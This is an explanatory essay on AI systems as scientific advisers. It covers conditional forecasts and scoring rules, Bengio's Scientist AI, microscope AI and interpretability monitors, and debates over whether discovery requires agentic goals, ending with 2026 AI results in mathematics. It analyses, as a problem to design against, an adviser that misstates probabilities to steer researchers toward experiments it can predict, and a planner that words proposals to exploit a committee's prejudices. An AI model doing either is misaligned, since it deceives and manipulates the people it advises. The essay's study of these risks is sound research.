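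Boeken and his co-authors recommend conditional forecasts. In their example, the probability of many cases is 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and publishing these probabilities doesn't change them. Advice to researchers often already has this form, since it describes what would happen if they ran a particular experiment.

However, conditional forecasts give the adviser a different kind of influence, because the researchers use them to decide what to do. Hudson discusses an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that can be adapted to the kidney researchers. Suppose compound A works with probability 0.5 and compound B with probability 0.25. The researchers test whichever looks better, and score the adviser's forecast for that compound by its squared error. If the adviser is honest, they test A and its expected error is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, they test B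 and its expected error is 0.1875, so it gets a better score by steering them to the worse compound. In general, this kind of scoring favours experiments with predictable results, which teach researchers the least.

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each on how much better it does than the others. With two, each gets its own score minus the other's. Steering the researchers towards B makes prediction equally easy for both, so neither gains, while a predictor that misjudges the tested compound scores lower than an honest one. Hudson proved that, under this scoring, people who act on the most favourable forecast for each option will choose the option they would choose if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition has that property, so honest conditional advice is unlikely to arise by accident.

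In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, models trained to compete became more accurate about all the actions. Models trained on ordinary scores became very accurate about the action taken but less accurate about the rest, and their users' results stopped improving earlier. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The options also have to be specific. If a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without naming a dish, the predictor can still influence what the professor orders. A research plan usually leaves many more choices open.

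Boeken and colleagues suggest another remedy. They estimate how far the forecast *p* was from the actual probability *q*, and leave the unpredictability of the event out of the score. With two independent outcomes of the same forecast, *y*₁ and *y*₂, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) does this, because its expected value is (*p* − *q*)². Both correct forecasts for the bank then have an expected error of zero. A laboratory can easily repeat a test to get two outcomes, but a bank goes through a given month only once. The score also gives the forecaster no reason to cause a run or to avoid one, so something else has to settle which correct forecast to publish.

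### Publication as an intervention

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves this choice to ordinary program code outside the model. The predictor, the core of Scientist AI, treats publication as an intervention, meaning an act from outside that sets the published number. It can then estimate the probability of a run given that someone publishes a forecast of 0.99, as it might estimate the effect of a drug. Its training never rewards it for what happens after publication.

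For the bank, an accurate predictor would give these answers:

| Published forecast | Predicted probability of a run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

The code looks for a value *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(run | do(publish *q*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's answer and "do" marks the intervention. It finds 0.1 and 0.99, and chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. In the Covid-19 example, where no single forecast is consistent, it could publish the one that comes closest.

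A further check compares the risk of harm if the system publishes the forecast with the risk if it publishes nothing. It measures each risk *q* in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*). If the harm is a bank run, publishing 0.99 raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 4.6. The code withholds any forecast that raises them by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold 0.99 but could still publish 0.1, which doesn't raise the log-odds at all.

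This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to make it. The code selects forecasts for their effects, like the traffic app that spreads drivers across two routes, and whoever writes the code sets its criteria. An investor who had bet against the bank could use the same predictor with code that prefers 0.99, and the published forecast would be just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to prevent this kind of deliberate misuse.

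The method also relies on the predictor accurately predicting how people respond to forecasts. One proposal is to add small artificial examples of self-affecting predictions to its training data, but these may not prepare it for real customers. A program can easily try every probability from 0.00 to 1.00, but it can't try every possible research plan.

### Reading the model without asking it anything

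*Microscope AI* avoids the problem of choosing answers because the AI doesn't give any. The idea is usually credited to Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Developers train a model to predict some data, and scientists then examine the model's inner workings to find out what it has learned. The kidney researchers might discover that a model trained to predict scarring relies on whether a compound blocks a particular protein. They would then have a new hypothesis to test, without the model having selected what to tell them. With no published forecast to score, the model wouldn't be rewarded for a bank run or a dull experiment.

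Scientists can already read some of what a model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts present at a model's intermediate layers. A tool like this might show that the scarring model represents "inflammation" when it processes a certain compound. To turn that into a theory, the researchers would also need to know how the model connects inflammation with scarring, and whether the connection holds for other compounds.

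Microscope AI would need something much closer to a full account of the model. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards one by breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Both teams now give less priority to the kind of research Microscope AI depends on.

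The team wants better ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. A monitor can be useful even if it recognises only a few warning signs, whereas microscope AI would have to recover a whole theory of kidney scarring. Another trained model could translate the internal activity into text, but the researchers would then be reading an AI's answers again and would need to know what that AI's training rewarded.

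## Whether discovery requires running the experiments oneself

Someone still has to test the kidney researchers' hypothesis, whether they get it by asking a model or by examining its inner workings. Some critics conclude that an AI kept out of the laboratory can't discover much. They argue that some knowledge comes only from intervening in the world, that someone has to choose the interventions well, and that whoever chooses them must also carry them out. Only the third claim counts against limiting an AI to advice, because an AI could meet the first two requirements by choosing experiments for people to run.

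### Observing and intervening

Suppose the researchers have records of thousands of laboratory mice. Half of the mice have a high level of a certain protein. Of those, 80% have scarred kidneys, compared with 20% of the others. The protein may cause scarring, or scarred kidneys may release the protein. Both theories fit the records equally well, and a million more records would only confirm the percentages.

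The theories differ about what happens if the researchers set the protein level themselves, for instance with a drug.

| | If the protein causes scarring | If scarring causes the protein |
|---|---|---|
| Scarring among mice observed to have high protein | 80% | 80% |
| Scarring among mice observed to have low protein | 20% | 20% |
| Scarring after researchers raise the protein in every mouse | 80% | 50% |
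| Scarring after researchers lower the protein in every mouse | 20% | 50% |

If scarring causes the protein, changing the protein does not affect the kidneys, and half the mice have scars whether or not their protein was changed. One experiment can therefore answer a question that records alone could not, however many there were.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. P(scarring | high protein) is the probability of scarring in a mouse found to have high protein. P(scarring | do(high protein)) is the probability after someone raises the mouse's protein. Pearl's third and highest level, above seeing and doing, covers questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular scarred mouse would have stayed healthy with less protein. Answering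 a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so passive observation alone can't answer questions about interventions, however large the data set.

Researchers usually randomise their interventions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) explain in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that randomising a variable removes the influence of all its other causes. If a coin toss decides which mice get the drug, their age, diet and existing scars can't affect the decision. Any later difference in scarring between the two groups must then come from the drug or from chance.

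Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of cause and effect when there are more than two variables. Suppose a gene and a salty diet are unrelated in mice generally, but each is linked to scarring, and scarred mice without the gene have usually eaten the salty diet. If no hidden factor is involved, the gene and the diet must both cause scarring. If scarring caused them both, they would be related in mice generally.

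Existing knowledge of causes can also take the place of an experiment. Suppose the researchers already know that scarring doesn't affect the protein, and that age is the only thing that affects both. They can then compare mice of the same age and average over all ages:

P(scarring | do(protein)) = Σ P(scarring | protein, age) × P(age).

The right-hand side of the formula contains only things the researchers can observe. But Pearl points out that in a case like this, the data can't test the assumptions behind the formula, so the answer is only as reliable as what the researchers knew beforehand.

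In general, observation only narrows the possible causal structures to a group that fit the data equally well (Choo and Shiragur, 2023, *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*). In 2022, Bareinboim and others proved the stronger result that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the effects of interventions (cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026).

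However, an AI can learn from interventions that people have already carried out. The medical literature includes the results of thousands of randomised trials, so a model trained on it has data that are not purely observational in Pearl's sense. Old measurements can also support new predictions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined.

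Mathematics, logic and much of theoretical computer science need no experiments, because a proof is enough. A proposed algorithm may need a test run, but only on a computer. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, so they combine observations with physics that other scientists have tested on Earth. The claim that knowledge requires intervention is strongest for new causal questions in fields like medicine, biology and chemistry, where existing theory can't reliably predict the answer.

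### How much an experiment can teach

Experiments cost money and time, so researchers need to pick ones that will teach them a lot. The usual measure of this is *information gain*, the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty between theories. Uncertainty is measured in bits, as the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and a theory that is certain has an entropy of 0. The information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it.

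Suppose the two theories about the protein are equally likely, and a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. After a positive result, the first theory has a probability of 0.9, and after a negative result it has a probability of 0.1. Either way, the remaining entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47,

so the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the probabilities of a positive result are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the remaining entropy is 0.97 and the gain is only 0.03 bits. The researchers would have to repeat this weaker test about 40 times, and go with the majority of the results, to be right as often as with one run of the stronger test.

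The gain also depends on what the researchers already believe. If they were 99% sure of one theory, even the stronger test would yield only about 0.02 bits. An unpredictable result can also be uninformative. For example, a coin toss provides no evidence about scarring, because its odds are the same under both theories.

A good plan, made before any results come in, can reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt and his co-authors studied how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among *N* variables, assuming no hidden common causes and no causal loops. If each experiment randomises one variable, the worst case takes *N* − 1 experiments. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂ *N* + 1 are enough. For 64 genes, the number falls from 63 to 7. Each experiment randomises about half of the genes, in groupings that eventually separate every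 pair.

Choosing tests by information gain only counts disagreement between theories that someone has thought of, so it can miss what none of them predicts. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested a related strategy, which is to measure where the current theories disagree most. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to discover the equation behind a simulated system. In each of 12 rounds, the model could propose equations and named two conditions to measure, and a program returned the readings. The true curve had a narrow peak that covered 7% of one variable's range, and the starting data did not include it.

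Measuring at random would have reached the peak region in 82% of trials. Sonnet reached it in 19 of 32 trials (59%) and GPT in only one. Sonnet found the right equation in 7 trials and GPT in none. The simple curves that fitted the starting data agreed across the unmeasured gap and differed mainly near one end of the range. GPT kept measuring near that end, even though its three best equations typically differed by less than the noise in a single measurement.

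An experiment has no information gain if all the listed theories predict the same result, even if they are all wrong. An adviser that kept some probability on an unknown peak would calculate a positive gain from looking in the gap. A simpler remedy is to use some early experiments to measure the widest gaps, whatever the theories predict. Repeatedly measuring the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region in all 32 trials. Cang recommends spreading early measurements this way, then concentrating on anything surprising. In a larger set of its trials, Sonnet found the right equation in all ten where it measured at least three points across the peak.

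### A research cycle run by people

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI divides the choosing and the performing between the AI and people.

1. The AI assigns probabilities to competing theories that could explain the data so far.
2. It proposes experiments, with a higher chance of proposing those that have a higher information gain.
3. A guardrail, which estimates the risk of harm, filters out dangerous or unethical experiments.
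4. People carry out the proposed experiments or simulate them.
5. They add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

Nobody can list every possible experiment and calculate its information gain, so the proposal adds two more neural networks. One estimates the gain of any experiment described to it. The other generates experiments and learns to favour those with high estimates.

The first network can learn from imaginary experiments. The developers take a candidate experiment, draw a theory at random according to its current probability, and then draw a result that this theory would predict. They calculate

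log₂ [P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment)],

which measures how much more likely the result is under that theory than on average across all the theories. For the stronger protein test, a positive result is likely with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.5 on average, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. A negative result gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Weighted by how often each would happen, these average to 0.53 bits, the same information gain as before. Nobody has to touch a mouse until the AI has compared many experiments this way.

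The cycle doesn't remove the blind spot that Cang found. The proposal accepts that the AI can miss a good theory entirely, and suggests including at least every theory that human scientists have already put forward.

Developers can give the AI experimental results without rewarding it for influencing people. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues allow later observations only as ordinary data in a larger data set, for a new training run. The current run doesn't use them, and developers don't choose between versions of the predictor by how well each version's advice turned out. The predictor can still learn that a compound failed, but training won't have favoured the advice that led to the test.

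Retraining a large model after every test would be slow. The researchers could instead include the latest result in their next question, which would take seconds. But if they also ran every experiment the model proposed, they would be doing by hand what a scaffold does when it turns a predictor into an agent.

### Must the chooser also perform?

Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools even at learning and prediction, partly because they can choose their own data. A learner gains little from most data points because it could already largely predict them, so choosing the right ones can save a lot of effort. On one simple problem, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). Gwern adds that an agent can always choose only to communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more.

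Finding a threshold shows how large the savings can be. Suppose the kidney researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a compound among 1,024 evenly spaced doses. They know that the highest dose works and that every dose above the threshold works, and their test never gives a wrong result.

If each test can depend on the last, they start with dose 512. If it works, the threshold is at 512 or below, and if it doesn't, the threshold is above. Either result halves the possibilities, a gain of 1 bit of information. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But if they must fix all the tests in advance, they need to test every dose from 1 to 1,023. If they left out dose 700, for example, they couldn't tell a threshold of 700 from one of 701.

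These savings come from feedback. A person can test dose 512, tell the AI the result and ask what to test next, and the search will still take ten tests, as many as an agent with a robotic laboratory would need. Gwern contrasts the agent with a tool AI that "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset", but an adviser that receives each new result doesn't have a static dataset.

The researchers don't need to report back after every test. They could test 31 doses at once, spaced 32 apart, which would narrow the threshold to 32 possibilities. A second batch of 31 would then find it.

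| Rounds of testing | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

A single report between two batches eliminates 94% of the tests. Choo and Shiragur proved that a similar trade-off holds for discovering causal structures. With *n* variables and *r* rounds (up to log₂ *n*), the ratio of the experiments needed in the worst case to the minimum needed to confirm the right answer is proportional to *r* × *n*^(1/*r*). They motivate the problem with a research institute where scientists propose batches of experiments and technicians run them, with some overhead for coordinating each round. The Scientist AI cycle divides labour in the same way, as human researchers have long done.

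Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results doesn't help with every problem. Eberhardt and his co-authors note that when each experiment can randomise only one of *N* variables, the worst case still takes *N* − 1 experiments. In that case, every variable is causally connected to every other, so a result about one pair reveals little about the rest.

Gwern's argument is more convincing when learning requires a very large number of attempts. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. No person could have relayed all those games, but they took place inside a computer, so AlphaGo didn't need to act on the outside world. Learning to control a robot arm through a human intermediary is harder. Gwern points out that a data set of random arm movements might contain no successful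 grips, so the learner has to keep trying its best movement and improving on it. This would take far too long if a person had to relay every attempt. A simulator could help if its objects behaved enough like real ones.

### The case for active interaction

In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) argues that larger models and more data won't be enough for scientific discovery. According to Duraisamy, training on static data can teach only correlations, while discovery depends on knowing what happens when someone deliberately changes a system. That knowledge has to come from interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model of it. Michael Faraday, for example, discovered by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. He couldn't have deduced this from Maxwell's equations, which didn't exist yet.

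This is a good argument against an adviser that never receives new data, but it is weaker against one whose proposals people test, because the AI can interact with the world through them. If an AI had proposed Faraday's experiment and Faraday had reported that the needle moved, the AI would have had the same evidence for electromagnetic induction as he did. Duraisamy's own design also gives people a permanent role. Experimental feedback is often ambiguous, and Duraisamy argues that this will always require human judgement. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) likewise includes a process run by people among the settings in which an AI can learn to do science. The essential condition is that the AI doesn't choose the result of the observation.

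In *Embodied Science*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for letting the AI perform the experiments. They argue that autonomous discovery breaks down if an AI has to leave either perception or physical action to others, because its feedback is then indirect and delayed, and even excellent predictions may never get beyond recommendations. An AI connected to the instruments could zoom in on something odd, recalibrate a sensor or switch to another kind of measurement while the sample was still there.

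But they count a system as successful only if it can complete many research cycles with minimal human intervention. An advisory system fails this test by definition, even if its advice leads to a discovery every month. Their argument does show that an AI in the laboratory could gather better evidence from each experiment. To show that an advisory system can't make discoveries, they would need to identify a kind of evidence that people can't collect and pass on. Zooming in on a sample hardly qualifies, since a technician can do it on request, although perhaps too late.

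### What relaying costs

How much the delay matters depends on how long the experiment takes. Suppose a person needs a day to pass each result to the AI and set up the next test. Ten rounds of two-week tests on kidney tissue will then take 150 days instead of 140, while ten rounds of one-minute tests will take ten days instead of ten minutes. Running the one-minute tests in two batches of 31 would reduce this to about two days but require 52 extra tests. For fast experiments, a laboratory that relies on people for these steps could fall well behind an automated competitor.

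Errors can be more serious, because each choice depends on earlier reports. If a person has a 2% chance of misreporting any one result, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake in ten rounds. Suppose the real threshold is dose 300, but someone reports that dose 512 didn't work. The AI will then search only the higher doses and settle on 513. A second test of dose 512 would expose the mistake. If two people independently recorded separate runs of each test, with a third run whenever they disagreed, the chance of a mistake in the whole search would fall to about 1%. This would raise the number of tests from ten to only about 20. Machines make errors too, and an instrument that has drifted out of calibration may give the same wrong reading every time.

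Laboratory skill is harder to pass on, since people often use it without putting it into words. A technician may notice that some cells look unhealthy or that a dish has dried out at the edge, and record only that the compound had no effect. Zhuang and colleagues point out that tidy data sets leave out this kind of context, along with instrument drift and failed runs. In Duraisamy's example, a failed attempt to make a chemical may mean that the equipment was badly calibrated, the model was wrong or the reaction is impossible. An AI that receives only the word "failed" can't tell which. Researchers can reduce the problem by sending the AI photographs, raw instrument files and the technician's comments, and by letting it ask questions.

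Written plans also leave out details, such as how hard to shake a flask. An experienced technician knows these from practice and can often rescue a badly described experiment, but a robot needs someone to specify them. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that automated laboratories still take substantial human effort to calibrate, maintain and adapt to new experiments. An AI that runs its own tests therefore still depends on skills that people may never have written down.

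## Whether research requires pursuing goals in thought

A technician can run experiments for an AI and report the results, but the AI has to do its own thinking. Before it can give the kidney researchers a proposal worth testing, it has to decide which explanations to work out in detail, which to drop, and how long to continue when nothing fits. Several writers argue that a system that makes these decisions well is already an agent, even if it never affects anything outside its own reasoning. If they are right, limiting an AI to advice removes most of the actions available to it but leaves it goal-directed.

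### Choosing what to think about

Thinking without direction is far too slow, and most of the work is telling promising lines of thought from dead ends. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one that works. Trying every combination could take 10²⁰ attempts. A system that recognises a wrong option as soon as it tries one needs at most 10 × 20 = 200. If it can detect mistakes only after every fifth step, it needs up to 4 × 10⁵ = 400,000.

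Gwern counts a program's choices about its own computation as actions, even though they happen inside the computer. A neural network with an attention mechanism gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A system can also choose how long to compute. If ninety problems out of a hundred take a minute each and the other ten take an hour each, giving every problem an hour takes 6,000 minutes, while stopping as soon as each is solved takes 690. Gwern argues that the methods that teach an AI to act well also teach it to make these internal choices and to choose its own training data. On this view, layers rather than a firm boundary separate a program from its environment, and the program can do more as it learns to control more of them.

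The examples show that internal choices are valuable, but they don't show that these choices must serve an aim outside the computation. A network computes its attention weights with a formula whose settings were adjusted during training to improve the network's outputs. If the hospital started ignoring those outputs, the trained network would still weight its inputs the same way, so by the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, it isn't choosing the weights for their effect on the hospital.

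Computing time is a more awkward case because it is also a resource in the outside world. A system rewarded for each problem it solves would gain by getting more computers, if it could. With a fixed budget that it can't change, the system can still divide its time between problems.

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, defended research on oracles, partly because a safe oracle could help people work out how to build safe agents. He later doubted that a system trained only to predict could be inventive enough. In his later view, a mind that makes discoveries has to try out thoughts and learn from rewards which kinds of thought are useful. This is reinforcement learning applied to thoughts instead of movements, and it may teach the system to value things its developers did not intend.

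How worrying this is depends on what training rewards. If proof-checking software scores each attempt, training favours thoughts that lead to valid proofs. The resulting system pursues goals in its reasoning, but the scoring doesn't reward it for what people later do with the proof. Byrnes worries about what the system learns to value, which may differ from what the scoring measured.

### From hard science to goals

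Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett set out the argument in more detail in a 2024 report. They considered AI that could greatly speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, and their examples included the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They concluded that such an AI would be approximately *consequentialist*, meaning that its behaviour would be well described as taking actions to achieve particular outcomes.

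Their definition of a consequentialist goal is

*I*(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε,

where *a* is the AI's early actions, *s* is the later state of the world, *g* is the goal and ε is a small number. *I* is mutual information, the amount that learning one thing tells you about another. Once you know how things turned out, knowing what the AI did on the way tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. Constraints work the other way round. Whether an AI always acted kindly depends on its actions, and the eventual outcome adds almost nothing.

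The argument starts from the claim that people can specify a hard scientific problem only by the outcome they want, because nobody can write down the steps to an unknown discovery. For cancer, they can only describe success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

But the outcome doesn't have to be a change in the wider world. A valid proof fits the definition, because its validity depends only on the resulting text, not on how anyone found it. The same goes for a theory that explains the existing data on kidney scarring. The formula doesn't specify how much of the world *s* covers, so it applies equally to an AI whose goal is a correct page of algebra and to one whose goal is to run a hospital.

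Gillen and Barnett's second premise is that research involves obstacles nobody foresaw. These are too varied for developers to prepare a response to each one, and working out every response in advance would take too much computing. It is more efficient for the AI to keep track of the outcome it is aiming for and work out what to do when an obstacle appears. If it has overcome a hundred obstacles of a certain kind, it can probably overcome the next.

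A reader of the report answered with the example of chess. An engine constantly finds good moves in positions nobody has seen before, but it doesn't try to stop its user from switching it off. Its search covers only what happens on the board. In principle, an AI could likewise select its results for scientific merit, without regard to what people will do with them. The reply was that such a boundary would be extremely hard to keep in an AI capable of science. The AI might act in the real world to get computing power for a calculation it needed.

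The kidney project shows how the boundary could fail. A chemical that breaks down too quickly in the blood is an obstacle within the scientific problem. A funding committee that doubts the project is also an obstacle, and a planner could overcome it by wording the proposal to suit the committee's prejudices. An adviser asked for the most informative experiment has no reason to consider the committee, but if the researchers ask for the plan most likely to end in an approved drug, the committee becomes part of the problem. The boundary therefore depends largely on how people phrase their requests and on whether training has taught the AI to stick to them.

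The third premise is that the AI will have to learn facts and skills that it lacked at the start, and direct this learning itself. For example, it has to notice that it doesn't know the value of a physical constant, then look it up or measure it. Noticing the gap is part of thinking, but a person can do the measuring, as in the research cycle for Scientist AI. A greater difficulty is that learning changes the AI, so the results of tests run before a project may not hold for the system that finishes it.

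Gillen and Barnett's conclusion is plausible for research on this scale, given that they didn't claim the AI would pursue outcomes perfectly or by any means necessary. A system that keeps making progress despite repeated surprises will behave as if it is pursuing a goal. This doesn't settle how long it would keep that goal or how much of the world the goal would concern. Their argument that such a system would be dangerous also depends on the premise that training on behaviour can't determine which goal the system has, because many goals would produce the same behaviour in training.

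### Long projects

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI able to complete long tasks will tend to want things "in the behaviorist sense". He meant that when something interferes, the AI finds another way to the same end, not that it has feelings. That end needn't be the one its developers trained it for.

This seems right about whatever keeps a long project on course, but that may not be a single AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and a stopping point. Research and development was his main example. In the kidney project, one service might search the literature, another propose mechanisms, a third look for flaws in them and a fourth design experiments. The project may run for five years without any service working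 on it for more than a day. Its continuity comes from the files and from the people who read them and decide what to do next.

Gillen and Barnett's account of research creates a problem for this picture. Much of the work has to happen in order, because a discovery in March changes what is worth doing in April, so someone has to keep reassigning the services. A person could do this if the services produced ten results a week. If they produced a thousand a day, the researchers would probably hand the job to another AI, whose task would last as long as the project.

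Ordinary code could direct the search instead. A simple program might keep a list of unfinished lines of reasoning, have the model score each one and extend the best by a step, and drop any that score below 0.05. It would repeat this until it found an answer or reached a set limit. The model would not need to retain the goal between calls. Bengio's Scientist AI relies on a similar separation between the predictor and the code that calls it.

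The whole system still pursues a goal, as the combination of critic and actor does in reinforcement learning. But its goal and budget are in code that people can read and change. The program is only as good as the scores, however. If the model undervalues strange ideas, the search will drop them early. Deciding when to trust a strange idea may be the skill that Byrnes thinks has to be learned by reward.

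### Choosing the problem

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, goes further, arguing that a system able to create explanations would choose its own problems and might refuse ours. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by deriving them from data. He thinks a mind that can do this must also be able to criticise and replace the question it was given or the standard for a good answer. In his view, a program that searches for the best answer by someone else's fixed standard isn't creating explanations, however well it performs.

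Scientists often succeed by changing the question. The kidney researchers might ask which compound reduces scarring, when the more useful question is why some patients never develop scars. An adviser could report that the original question rests on a mistake, suggest a better one, and still leave the researchers to decide which to pursue.

Deutsch would probably answer that an adviser that needs permission to pursue an idea will miss the ideas that nobody would have approved. This is a drawback, though mainly for ideas that take a lot of work before they look promising. If exploring an idea takes an hour of computing, the researchers can approve all explorations of that size in advance, within a budget. The AI would then be free to choose which problems to think about, which is most of what Deutsch asks for, and people would still choose the experiments.

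### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because a proof requires no action on the outside world. Until recently, nobody knew whether AI could produce important new mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. The model found an infinite family of better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

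OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, without training it specifically for mathematics or building a scaffold to search through proof strategies. The model therefore had to choose its strategy in its own reasoning, which suggests that separate search code isn't essential for results of this kind.

More results soon followed. On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model had produced them for less than $2,000 each, at the prices the company charged for an existing model. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success. That makes the method's reliability hard to judge, though it doesn't affect the validity of the ten solutions. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved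 math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 results at once in October.

The best record of how an AI worked comes from a smaller result, on the *Riemann hypothesis*. Posed in 1859, the hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

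Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude worked in Claude Code, a scaffold that lets it run programs. It came up with 650 ideas and tried them, but none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of itself. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and reviewed each other's work. After Claude had its result, subagents looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had found it before, and proved it again from scratch. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, which are words or parts of words.

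The system itself chose approaches and dropped dead ends, which the arguments above treat as marks of an agent. It is less clear whether it persisted on its own. Claude was sceptical at first that it could make progress, and Sumner's messages, which Anthropic thought helped, were mostly variations on "keep going". Within the second session, the system kept itself working for a day and a half, but a person had decided to continue after 650 failures.

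The result also bears on Deutsch's claim. Claude didn't solve the problem it was given, but it found and proved something valuable about a related one. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is at least a modest case of an AI changing the question, though Claude did so during an assignment and didn't choose the subject.

### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

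Anthropic didn't expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof that he had found with Claude by another route. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement. Its timeline begins with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and reaches the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

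Alpöge described a division of labour quite unlike Sumner's. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, by his account, Claude far outpaced him. One of its contributions concerned an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument counts points *with multiplicity*, just as a curve that only touches a line is counted as meeting it twice. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

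According to *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column on mathematics and AI, this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the August session that an AI can direct a long investigation by itself. It is good evidence that something closer to an advisory system can work, with a person supplying the direction and the AI doing much of the reasoning.

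Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, which Williams thought was probably more than people had ever written in Lean. The broad outline in Alpöge's announcement made no sense to experts. One told Quanta Magazine that the "only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within about a day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks.

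1. The hypothesis itself was already stated in Mathlib, where experts had examined the wording.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

Two of the checking programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual foundations of mathematics. The checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original couldn't affect them. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the whole export in under 28 minutes.

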